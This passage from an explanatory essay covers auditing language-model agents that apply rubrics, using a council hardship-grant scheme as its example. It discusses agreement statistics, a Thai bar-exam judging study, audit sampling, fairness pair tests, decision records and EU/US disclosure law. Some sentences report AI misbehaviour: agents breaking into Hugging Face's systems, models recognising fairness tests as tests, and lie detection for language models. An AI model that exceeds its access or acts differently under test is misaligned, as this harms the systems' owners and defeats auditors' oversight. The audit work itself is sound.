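| Caseworker: met | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Caseworker: unmet | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model and the caseworker agreed on 90 of the 100 applicants, but a model that ignored the files and always answered "met" would have agreed with the caseworker just as often. Of the ten applicants who the caseworker thought failed the criterion, the model agreed on only five.

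Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the raters would agree by chance. If each answered "met" for a random 90% of applicants, both would say "met" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would say "unmet" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

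A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The model that always answers "met" has a raw agreement of 90% but a kappa of 0. If half the applicants had met the criterion and the raters had still disagreed on ten, five in each direction, raw agreement would also be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

When raters give marks rather than yes-or-no answers, a weighted kappa treats 7 against 8 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 8. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works for more than two raters and falls below 0 if they disagree more than they would by chance. These measures only describe how much raters agree, so they can't show which rater is right.

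### Three examiners and 26 models

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) compared people and models on a mock Thai bar exam. Passing the real exam is a requirement for becoming a judge, among other things. Eight language models and 42 students and legal practitioners answered three essay questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council then each marked every answer from five selected participants, which gave 15 answers with three human marks each. The examiners worked independently and did not agree beforehand on how to read the rubric.

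Twenty-six models marked the same 15 answers. Every rater had the question, the official marking regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. Under the regulation, the rater first decides whether the candidate's conclusion is correct, then classifies the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 with unusable reasoning, 5 or 6 with acceptable reasoning, and 7 or 8 with good reasoning.

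Most of the human disagreement came from three answers to one question. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the reference answer. The table shows the marks given by the examiners and by three leading models the researchers studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
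|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six raters identified the same omission in answer C1: the candidate had left out the section number. Examiner A considered this decisive and classed the reasoning as unusable. Examiners B and C thought the candidate had covered the substance of the section without naming it, and classed the reasoning as good. The three models classed it as "acceptable", a category no examiner used. The regulation has no rule for this kind of omission, so its wording can't settle which rating was right.

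Across all 15 answers, the three models agreed with one another more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners, and the average weighted kappa between pairs was 0.71 for the models and 0.47 for the examiners. Most of the gap in alpha came from three contested answers. Without them, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

The sample is too small to show that models generally apply rubrics more consistently than people. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha is −0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for the difference between the two groups is 0.03 to 0.76. Only one examiner took the strict view, and that examiner also gave 0 to another answer that the others marked 4 and 3, so general severity may explain part of the gap. The study also covers only one regulation and one area of law. But it does show that qualified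 people can agree on the facts, read the same rubric and still give marks of 1 and 8, so a candidate who had read the regulation couldn't have predicted the mark without knowing who the examiner would be.

But the examiners' disagreement also exposed a gap in the regulation, which the Bar Council could now fill. Someone who saw only the models' marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 for C1 would have had little reason to suspect that the rule was unclear.

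Larger comparisons tend to involve grading AI answers, where the result doesn't affect anyone's job or housing. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people checked 600 judgments that GPT-4o, an older model, made about 100 chatbot answers. Each answer was judged on six criteria, two for firm requirements and four for softer qualities. People and the model agreed 90.9% of the time when some criteria were weighted more heavily than others. The disagreements were mostly on the softer criteria, such as completeness and clarity.

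The 90.9% isn't corrected for chance agreement. If it were ordinary percentage agreement, kappa would be 0.82 if the people and the model had each judged half the criteria met, and 0.49 if they had each judged nine in ten met. Xie and colleagues also designed some of the answers in their collection to score very high or very low, which probably made many judgments easy. Hardship applications aren't designed that way. The study supports the narrower finding that people and models disagree more often where the wording is vague, which fits the Thai result.

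### When agreement comes from a shared mistake

Suppose that two raters judge a yes-or-no criterion, that half the cases meet it, and that each rater is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases, for a kappa of 0.64. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every case, for a kappa of 1, even though each is still right only 90% of the time. Higher agreement can therefore mean that the second rater adds nothing.

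Language models can make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text, developers train them in similar ways, and some models learn from the outputs of others. For example, language models repeated most of Jev's errors.

The Thai study suggests something similar about interpretation. On the three contested answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks of 5 or more, near those of the lenient examiners, B and C. Three fell between these and the marks of the strict examiner, A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with marks of 1 and 0.5 on two of the answers, but it gave the third 5.5. If the models had varied as the three examiners did, eight or nine would have taken the strict view, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on a single strict examiner. The lenient group included large and small models from many companies, so adding another company's model to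 the panel would probably not have added the strict reading.

The models' agreement didn't depend entirely on the rubric. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the marking regulation from the prompt, alpha for the three leading models fell from 0.77 to 0.57. That was still higher than the alpha for the examiners, who had the regulation. The models could still see the reference answer, and the three contested answers had lowered the examiners' alpha. But some of the models' agreement must have come from the reference answer or from habits they shared, rather than from the regulation.

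The majority reading may still be right, but a council can't confirm a refusal by asking two more models. It also can't avoid the problem by choosing the model that agrees best with its caseworkers on average, because that test favours the majority's reading. If a third of the caseworkers think that loans from relatives shouldn't count as support, the chosen model will probably never apply their reading, even if they have a good argument for it.

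### One reading for every applicant

A single model's quirk also affects more people than a single caseworker's. Suppose 12 caseworkers share 6,000 applications a year equally, and 300 of the applicants have lost between 15% and 25% of their income. If one caseworker privately uses a 25% cut-off, about 25 of them lose points. If a model handles every application and uses that cut-off, all 300 do.

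The caseworker's cut-off is also easier to notice, because her colleagues give points to similar applicants. With one model, there may be no such contrast, and all the refusals look consistent with each other. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, though the scale allowed half marks. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so someone who read just one would have found nothing odd, but the pattern is plain from the full list of marks.

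Zerilli and his co-authors considered the objection that one algorithm can affect far more people than one official. They replied that some officials also have enormous influence, and that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They argued that wider effects raise the stakes and so call for more transparency, whether a person or a machine decides. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines deserve special treatment. But a supreme court publishes its ruling, and lawyers can argue about it. The model's 25% cut-off has similar effects, and people at the council may not know it exists.

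Once somebody finds the error, it is easier to correct if it was applied uniformly. The council can correct the wording, rerun the 6,000 applications and identify those whose results change. Undoing the caseworker's private cut-off would mean finding her old files and asking someone else to judge them again.

The evidence therefore partly supports Hill. The models varied less than the people did on the contested exam answers, but some of their failures were ones a colleague wouldn't expect. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then placed the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct.

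### It depends on who can run the tests

How much people can learn about a model depends on their access to it. The comparison below assumes that a caseworker will answer questions honestly and that an auditor can run any number of applications through the version of the model that made the decisions.

| Question | Caseworker | Model, with access to the rubric and decision letters only | Model, with access to rerun cases |
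|---|---|---|---|
| How large a fall counts as "substantial"? | She can say, but may be mistaken about her own practice | Unknown, unless the letter reveals it | The auditor varies the payslips |
| Would a clumsier letter have changed this decision? | Almost impossible to establish | Unknown | The auditor edits the letter |
| Would the same file get the same result again? | Hard to test, because she may remember it | Unknown | The auditor repeats the run |
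| How would an unforeseen case come out? | Colleagues can make a reasonable guess | A guess, with less to support it | Known only for the cases the auditor thinks of |
| Who can be held to the stated reason? | The caseworker | The council | The council |

Repeating a run is informative even for a fixed model, because some models vary more than others. Akarajaradwong and his co-authors ran the three leading models three more times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude's marks hardly changed between runs (alpha 0.998), while GPT-5.4 Pro's varied more (alpha 0.877).

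An auditor who can rerun cases can learn things about a model's decisions that she could never learn about a caseworker's. She can find the cut-off to within a percentage point and test one applicant's refusal directly. But she is less able to predict how a model will treat an untested situation than how a caseworker will, and access to the model's activations wouldn't necessarily help.

Without that access, which most applicants lack, the rubric is less transparent when a model applies it than when a caseworker does. The reader has the same words and a similar letter, but she has less shared background for guessing how the model applied those words, and nobody to ask. The woman with the 18% fall can ask a caseworker how he interpreted "substantial", but she can't find the model's cut-off unless the council, or someone acting for her, runs her application again with different payslips.

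## What does a full audit consist of?

Changing a payslip or swapping two definitions settles one narrow point about an agent. A full audit uses such tests to judge a claim about the whole system. Suppose the council adopted the 15% wording for the income criterion, used the agent from April to September 2026, and received 3,000 applications in that time. Its managers tell councillors that "the agent awards grants by our rubric", and an outside auditor has to find out whether this is true.

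### Turning a statement into a claim

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" can't be tested because it specifies none of these.

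In Zhao's constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The testable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments sent in March. It says that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment before each email was sent, and that the approval was stored on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval, which contradicts the claim. For another, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Because the approval may have existed, Zhao calls this case undecidable rather than a violation and asks the auditor to name the missing record.

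Zhao's example allows no exceptions, and the paper leaves sampling aside. The council doesn't claim to be perfect, so the auditor also needs an acceptable error rate. She and the council agree on these terms before she looks at any decisions:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 2 of the rubric, with the 15% wording |
| Decisions | All 3,000 applications received from April to September 2026 |
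| Records | The website's list of applications, kept by the IT team; the agent's decision records; the bank's list of payments |
| Error | A grant or refusal that differs from the one two caseworkers both reach from the same file |
| Verdict, from a random sample of 300 | Up to 3 errors support the claim that fewer than 3% of decisions are wrong, 15 or more contradict it, and 4 to 14 leave it undecided |
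| Groups | Separate results for self-employed applicants and for those who get help from relatives |

If they set the limit afterwards, a council with an error rate of 4% could decide that 5% had been acceptable all along.

The auditor then identifies the system version and checks that the rubric, prompt, model and code named in the decision records match those the council says it used. If the supplier changed the model in July, she has two systems to audit. Without these details, nobody can repeat the audit. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions based on changing text, released the record of a check on its reference answers but left out the versions and full prompts of the models that did it. Finally, she reads the rubric for defects and notices that the payslip wording still leaves out the self-employed.

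### How many cases are enough?

If the agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, all decided correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
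| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty flawless cases in a supplier's demonstration are still compatible with one wrong decision in seven. Any errors raise the upper bound on the error rate. In a sample of 300, one error puts the bound at about 1.6% and three put it at about 2.6%. Four put it just over 3%, which is why the agreed rule allows no more than three.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If an advice charity wrote 100 of the 300 letters from one template, the agent could make the same mistake in all 100, and the auditor would learn less from the sample than from 300 independent letters.

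A random sample also contains few people from small groups. The council had 60 self-employed applicants, 2% of the total, so a sample of 300 would include about six. Even if the agent decided all six correctly, its error rate for the group could be as high as 39%. The auditor therefore examines all 60. If only one applicant in 200 has fled her home, there is a 22% chance that the random sample contains no such applicant, so the auditor has to write test applications. She also writes some for people who can qualify without a fall in income, because the models in *Confidently Wrong* often failed on such alternative routes.

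Borderline cases need their own sample for a similar reason. Suppose the result for 150 applicants depends on whether help from relatives counts as "reasonable alternative support". If the agent got half of these wrong and everyone else right, its overall error rate would be 2.5%, within the agreed limit. The auditor searches the letters for mentions of such help and randomly selects 60 of the applications that mention it. When she combines her samples, she must weight each group by its share of all applicants, or the self-employed would count for far more than their 2% share.

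A combined score can hide poor results on individual sources, as an example from Zhao shows. The CatchBench benchmark uses 1,187 configurations from six sources to test methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task requires. One method scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower, but its scores on the separate sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On two sources it did slightly worse than a rule that flags everything. The 0.961 isn't impressive either, because a rule that looked only at the order of the entries scored a perfect 1 on that source.

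### Finding the right answers

Two caseworkers decide each sampled application without seeing the agent's decision or each other's. When they disagree, the auditor asks whether one of them made a mistake or the rubric allows both answers. In the check in *StreamDecisionBench*, answers differed from the reference answers only when the rules were read differently. If the rubric allows both answers for nine of the 60 applicants who get help from relatives, the auditor should report those nine separately.

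A reliability statistic that needs no right answers would save the council expensive caseworker time, but it can miss an agent's mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. KR-20, a standard statistic in educational testing, is higher when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it barely reflected the model's mistakes. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. An agent could likewise look more reliable in a month when applicants' circumstances differed more.

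Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, because it showed that the model accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The auditor should therefore report wrong "met" judgments separately from wrong "unmet" judgments for each criterion, which also shows the council which wording to fix.

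She also has to count unusable outputs. The model failed to return ten usable verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers. With a pass mark of five items, it passed or failed 92.8% of the remaining answers correctly, but only 79.5% of all 210 if unusable outputs count as errors. Zhu calculated the margins of error from the 13 questions behind the remaining 180 answers, rather than treating those answers as independent.

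### Pairs that differ in one trait

To test for discrimination, the auditor makes pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of one trait, such as a name associated with an ethnic group. Researchers use the same method, called a correspondence audit, when they send fictitious applications to employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls it the expensive gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. If the two applicants differ in race, gender and age at once, the auditor can see whom the agent favours but not which trait is responsible. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) accepts this limit for most of its pairs.

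Paired tests need many cases because both applications in most pairs get the same decision. Suppose 12 of 400 pairs get different decisions, nine favouring one group and three the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. With 4,000 pairs and a split of 90 to 30, the gap is still 1.5 percentage points, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of CVs for 6,006 job postings. The auditor can make her pairs more informative by choosing applications near the pass mark, since someone with eight points will probably get a grant under any name. Her result then applies only to borderline applicants.

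The published test closest to a hardship-grant decision is *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which contains 3,000 invented appeals for charitable aid. It pairs every demographic group with every cause of need equally often. Its developers warn that the overall bias score understates the gaps the same models show when the prompts disguise the test.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the charity results hold in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the charity study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. They found no such reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after correction for multiple testing.

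A clean result means little unless the test could have found a problem. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. Their method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

When asked to explain in their own words what an undisguised test request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave two applicants equal ranks when their files differed in only one detail, even if that detail was a hobby. The council's auditor should therefore submit the two files in a pair on different days, among ordinary applications.

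A carelessly constructed audit can create a gap between groups. In one part of the hiring study, the difference between Black and white applicants shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01 once Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for the two groups being assigned different applications.

The auditor also can't detect an unfair criterion by comparing pairs. If a rule required five years of residence, the agent would refuse a recent immigrant under any name, so every pair would match. The auditor needs to compare refusal rates between groups as well, then find out which criteria produce the differences.

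### Runs, wordings and models

Some models give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness setting at zero, as the repeated marking of the bar exam answers showed. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had two models answer 948 questions twice at that setting. One model's answers changed between right and wrong on 1% of its questions, and the other's on 8%. The auditor should therefore rerun each borderline application several times and report how often the decision changes.

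Reruns don't show how far the decision depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhu proposes giving a model the same cases under several paraphrases of the instruction, with the checklist unchanged, and splitting the variance in its scores into three parts: differences between cases, differences between wordings, and everything else. The dependability of a score under one wording is then:

variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between wordings + remaining variance)

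A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would look perfectly reliable on reruns, but this study would still detect a shift caused by the wording. Zhu tested the design only in simulation, and three wordings were too few for a precise estimate. For one simulated model, the estimate ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across most repetitions. The council should use more than three wordings and report the variance between wordings itself, because the ratio also depends on how varied the applicants are.

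Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, also vary the model, and estimate how risky each individual verdict is. In their tests, several models choose the better of two answers, sometimes with the answers swapped or the rubric reworded. They describe the log-odds that model j prefers a given answer in case i under condition c as:

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + noise

Here q is the preference the models share for that case, a is how strongly a model follows it, and b is the model's general leaning. The term δ is the effect of the condition on all the models, and κ is its additional effect on an individual model. Ba and colleagues treat a verdict as risky if the shared preference is weak, if individual models are unsure or differ from the others, or if it shifts when the conditions change.

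In one case, all the models chose the same wrong answer, but the verdict was among the most sensitive to changed conditions, so the method marked it for human review. On five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong in 27% of cases on average, compared with 15% in the half that the method rated safest. A council could use such a score to decide which files caseworkers read first, but it shouldn't approve the rest unseen, because a mistake that every model makes under every wording would still look safe. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which the council's supplier may not provide.

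### Tracing each error to its step

Suppose the auditor finds 28 wrong decisions: three in the random sample, 18 among the self-employed, and seven among applicants with help from relatives. Under the agreed rule she supports the overall claim, but the agent decided wrongly for nearly a third of the self-employed. She then looks for the step where each case went wrong.

| Step | How she checks it | Errors |
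|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The caseworkers used tax returns, which the text doesn't mention | 18 |
| Gathering evidence | She compares the documents available with those the agent opened | 4 |
| Extracting facts | She compares the recorded figures with the payslips | 1 |
| Judging a criterion | The agent had the right facts, but the caseworkers judged them differently | 5 |
| Adding the points | She recounts them | 0 |
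| Paying or refusing | She compares the decision with the bank's list | 0 |

A better model wouldn't help most of these people, because the council left them out of its rubric.

Software can label the steps in an agent's log automatically, but the labels need checking. Adeniji and colleagues had agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15% of the time. In one run, it returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model carried on with 6, without mentioning the mistake or using the calculator again. One detector correctly recorded that the wrong number had not carried into later steps, and another correctly recorded that the model had not repeated the calculation. Anyone reading the second label would think the model had accepted the calculator's answer, when it had replaced it with the right one. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected 10% to 85% of the faults whose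 effect the researchers could determine.

The detector for checking also produced false positives, because it counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model was stuck in a loop. It agreed with a human reviewer on 82.7% of runs, but most runs contained no checking, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.29. Both figures may be too high, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels. Two people who labelled other runs without seeing the automatic labels agreed with each other no better, so part of the problem is that "checking" is hard to define.

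Technical faults can also look like bad judgment. On a chemistry task without planted errors, one model scored 52% overall but 97% on the runs the server handled properly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting with each label the evidence for it, whether the detector's question applied to the case, whether the run ended early, and any human correction. If the council's software marks "income checked" whenever the agent opens a payslip, the auditor should also look for the figure the agent used.

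### What a decision record needs

Tracing errors depends on what the council stored when the agent made each decision.

| Item in the record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Application number, and times of receipt and decision | To match the record with the website's list |
| System version | To find every decision made by a faulty version |
| Documents available, documents opened, and the exact text the model received | To see whether the agent skipped a payslip or got only part of a letter |
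| Facts extracted, with their place in the documents | To catch misread figures |
| Judgment on each criterion, including "cannot assess" | To find where the agent and the caseworkers part ways |
| Points, decision and payment | To check the addition and what happened afterwards |
| Errors, time-outs and repeated attempts | To separate technical faults from judgments |
| Reasons sent to the applicant | To compare them with the judgments in the record |
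| Any change by a member of staff, with name and time | To know whose decision it was |

*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends recording this kind of information as events happen. It describes four levels of detail. The lowest keeps almost nothing and suits low-stakes work that people review. The next keeps enough for staff to reproduce what happened. The higher levels add the agent's reasoning, as far as the supplier reveals it, and protection against tampering.

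The council can't fill a gap in the record by giving an old file to today's model and asking why it refused the applicant. The model has no memory of the decision and may be a different version from the one that made it. It would read the file afresh and write a plausible reason, perhaps using a letter that arrived only with the appeal. Rerunning the original documents through the original version is more useful because it shows what that system tends to decide, but it doesn't recover the reason for one past decision.

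A record can be genuine and still incomplete. In Zhao's example, the agent's log has valid digital signatures and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Signatures protect the entries in a log but can't reveal that one is missing. Zhao cites an experiment in which this kind of protection, applied to a log kept by the agent's own software, caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all of them. If the council's website lists 3,000 applications and the agent's records contain 2,988, the auditor has to report that 12 people may never have received a decision, which she could not have learned from the agent's records alone.

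### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric text | Undefined words, missing cases, unexplained thresholds | How the agent applies them |
| Queries | Cut-offs, paired applications, deleted criteria, reruns | Whether past decisions came from the same system |
| Logs | Past decisions, documents opened, the step that failed | What the agent would have done with different facts |
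| Model internals | Whether the model uses a trait such as gender | Mistakes in the rubric, the council's code or the payments |

Researchers call query-only access "black-box" and access to the model's weights and activations "white-box", but they disagree about where logs belong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes logs as "grey-box" access, which is what an organisation that rents its model usually has. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts them under "outside-the-box", along with documents and source code. According to the forensics paper, a regulator called in after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs.

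More access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access. When the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average results, more queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, and access to internals reduced it by at most 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

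Access to internals did help when a company answered some queries with the model's response to another input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance. Internals also helped to detect lies by language models, but detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first two experiments used small classifiers with artificial data, so the numbers won't transfer to a grant agent. The council's auditor can still conclude that she should spend a limited budget for fairness testing on more queries, and that she shouldn't rely on a supplier's answers without checking them against the logs of real decisions.

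### The auditor's independence

The people with the most access to an AI system are often the least independent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams can examine its models most closely, while outside researchers and users notice behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. Outsiders may have to accept conditions to get access. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

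The council should let its auditor draw the sample herself from the website's list, pay her the same fee whatever she finds, and allow her to publish without its approval. The auditor should be someone who didn't help write the rubric and has no financial interest in the supplier. Neither the council nor the supplier should know which applications are tests.

She may want to use a language model to read thousands of files. It should come from a different developer than the agent's model, to reduce the risk of shared mistakes, and it shouldn't see the agent's decisions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of models that decide on complaints, used two models to check whether rewriting a complaint had changed its facts, and neither saw the decisions. The researchers planted 100 factual changes and accepted a model as an auditor only if it caught at least 80. One of the auditors, GPT-5.2,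 came from the same company as one of the audited models, so the two may still have shared some blind spots.

Besides knowing that a model detects 80% of wrong decisions, the council's auditor needs to know how often it flags correct ones. Suppose it flags 10% of them. If 12 of 300 decisions are wrong, the model will flag about ten of those, miss two, and raise 29 false alarms. A caseworker therefore has to read the flagged files and a random sample of the others. The auditor should also give the model a fixed method. The review of the kidney rules by Pollack and colleagues lacked one, so another run might sort the same material differently.

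### What the auditor reports

The auditor reports that three of the 300 randomly chosen decisions were wrong, which supports the claim of an error rate below 3%. She reports just as prominently that the agent wrongly refused 18 of the 60 self-employed applicants, that 12 applications have no decision record, and that the rubric doesn't settle nine of the cases involving relatives.

She also lists the audit's limits. Her pairs varied names, so they didn't test the effect of disability, or of ethnicity conveyed by dialect. She had no access to the model's internals. She invented the test applications from people who had fled their homes, and real ones may be less clear. Her results cover the version that ran from April to September, so if the supplier replaces the model in October, the council will need to run the tests again before repeating its claim.

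## What must be disclosed about a rubric, and to whom?

People want different information from the audit of the hardship scheme. A self-employed applicant whom the agent refused wants to know what counted against her and what she could send to change the result. A regulator or court wants the rubric, the decision records and the test results, to check whether the council broke the law. Other residents want to know the rules before they apply, but have no claim to read anyone else's file.

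The law roughly follows these needs, though it varies by country and by type of decision.

| Audience | General criteria | Reasons in one case | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | In the EU, an explanation of the method used on her data; in US lending, no | Yes | Usually no |
| Regulator or court | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they bear on the inquiry |
| Public | Only under particular rules, such as Medicare's | No | Seldom more than a summary |

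### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Suppose the council is in an EU country, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

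A council can't necessarily avoid these rules by having a caseworker sign each decision. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning may well apply to an agent whose recommendations caseworkers almost always accept.

The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, settled what the person can ask for. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

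The European Court of Justice held that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically could require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The company didn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not have been an adequate explanation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

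Disclosing the text of the hardship rubric would not be enough. The text doesn't tell the applicant whose pay fell by 18% which criteria she failed, and it doesn't mention the model's 25% cut-off, which is part of what the council "actually applied". A better letter would say: "Your pay fell by 18%, from £1,900 to £1,558. The system did not count this as substantial. It would have counted a 25% fall as substantial, and you would have received a grant." The council can write the last sentence truthfully only if it has tested the agent with different payslips. The case wasn't about language models, so it doesn't settle how much testing an organisation must do to find out what its system applied.

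### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide on public benefits, credit or jobs as high-risk. It puts duties on providers, which develop the systems, and on deployers, which use them. The council would be a deployer, and perhaps also a provider if it built the agent itself.

| Duty | What it requires | What the rubric's text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Records (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system logs events automatically, and provider and deployer keep the logs for at least six months | What happened in any actual case |
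| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | The provider explains the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight | How often the model errs, and for whom |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Trained people can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Who these people are and what they may do |
| Notice (Article 26) | The deployer tells people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | That a model is involved at all |
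| Explanation (Article 86) | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Both of these |

Providers must also keep technical documentation, including test reports, for the authorities. An applicant has no general right to see this documentation. She would learn why the agent refused her, but probably not that the agent had wrongly refused 18 of 60 self-employed people, unless the council published the audit or a court ordered it to.

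Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output, so it reaches cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas affected, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds access to essential services. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

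The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the chapter containing the postponed duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. Until someone settles the question, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

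### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, though the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her.

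A copy of the rubric would not satisfy this rule, because a list of everything the lender considers doesn't show which factors led it to reject a particular application. When the lender uses points, the commentary suggests identifying those factors by comparing the applicant's points on each one with the average for people who only just passed. If the pass mark is 60 and she scores 52, the lender would compare her points on each factor with the average for people who scored 60 or slightly more.

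| Factor | Maximum | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 30 | 28 | +2 |
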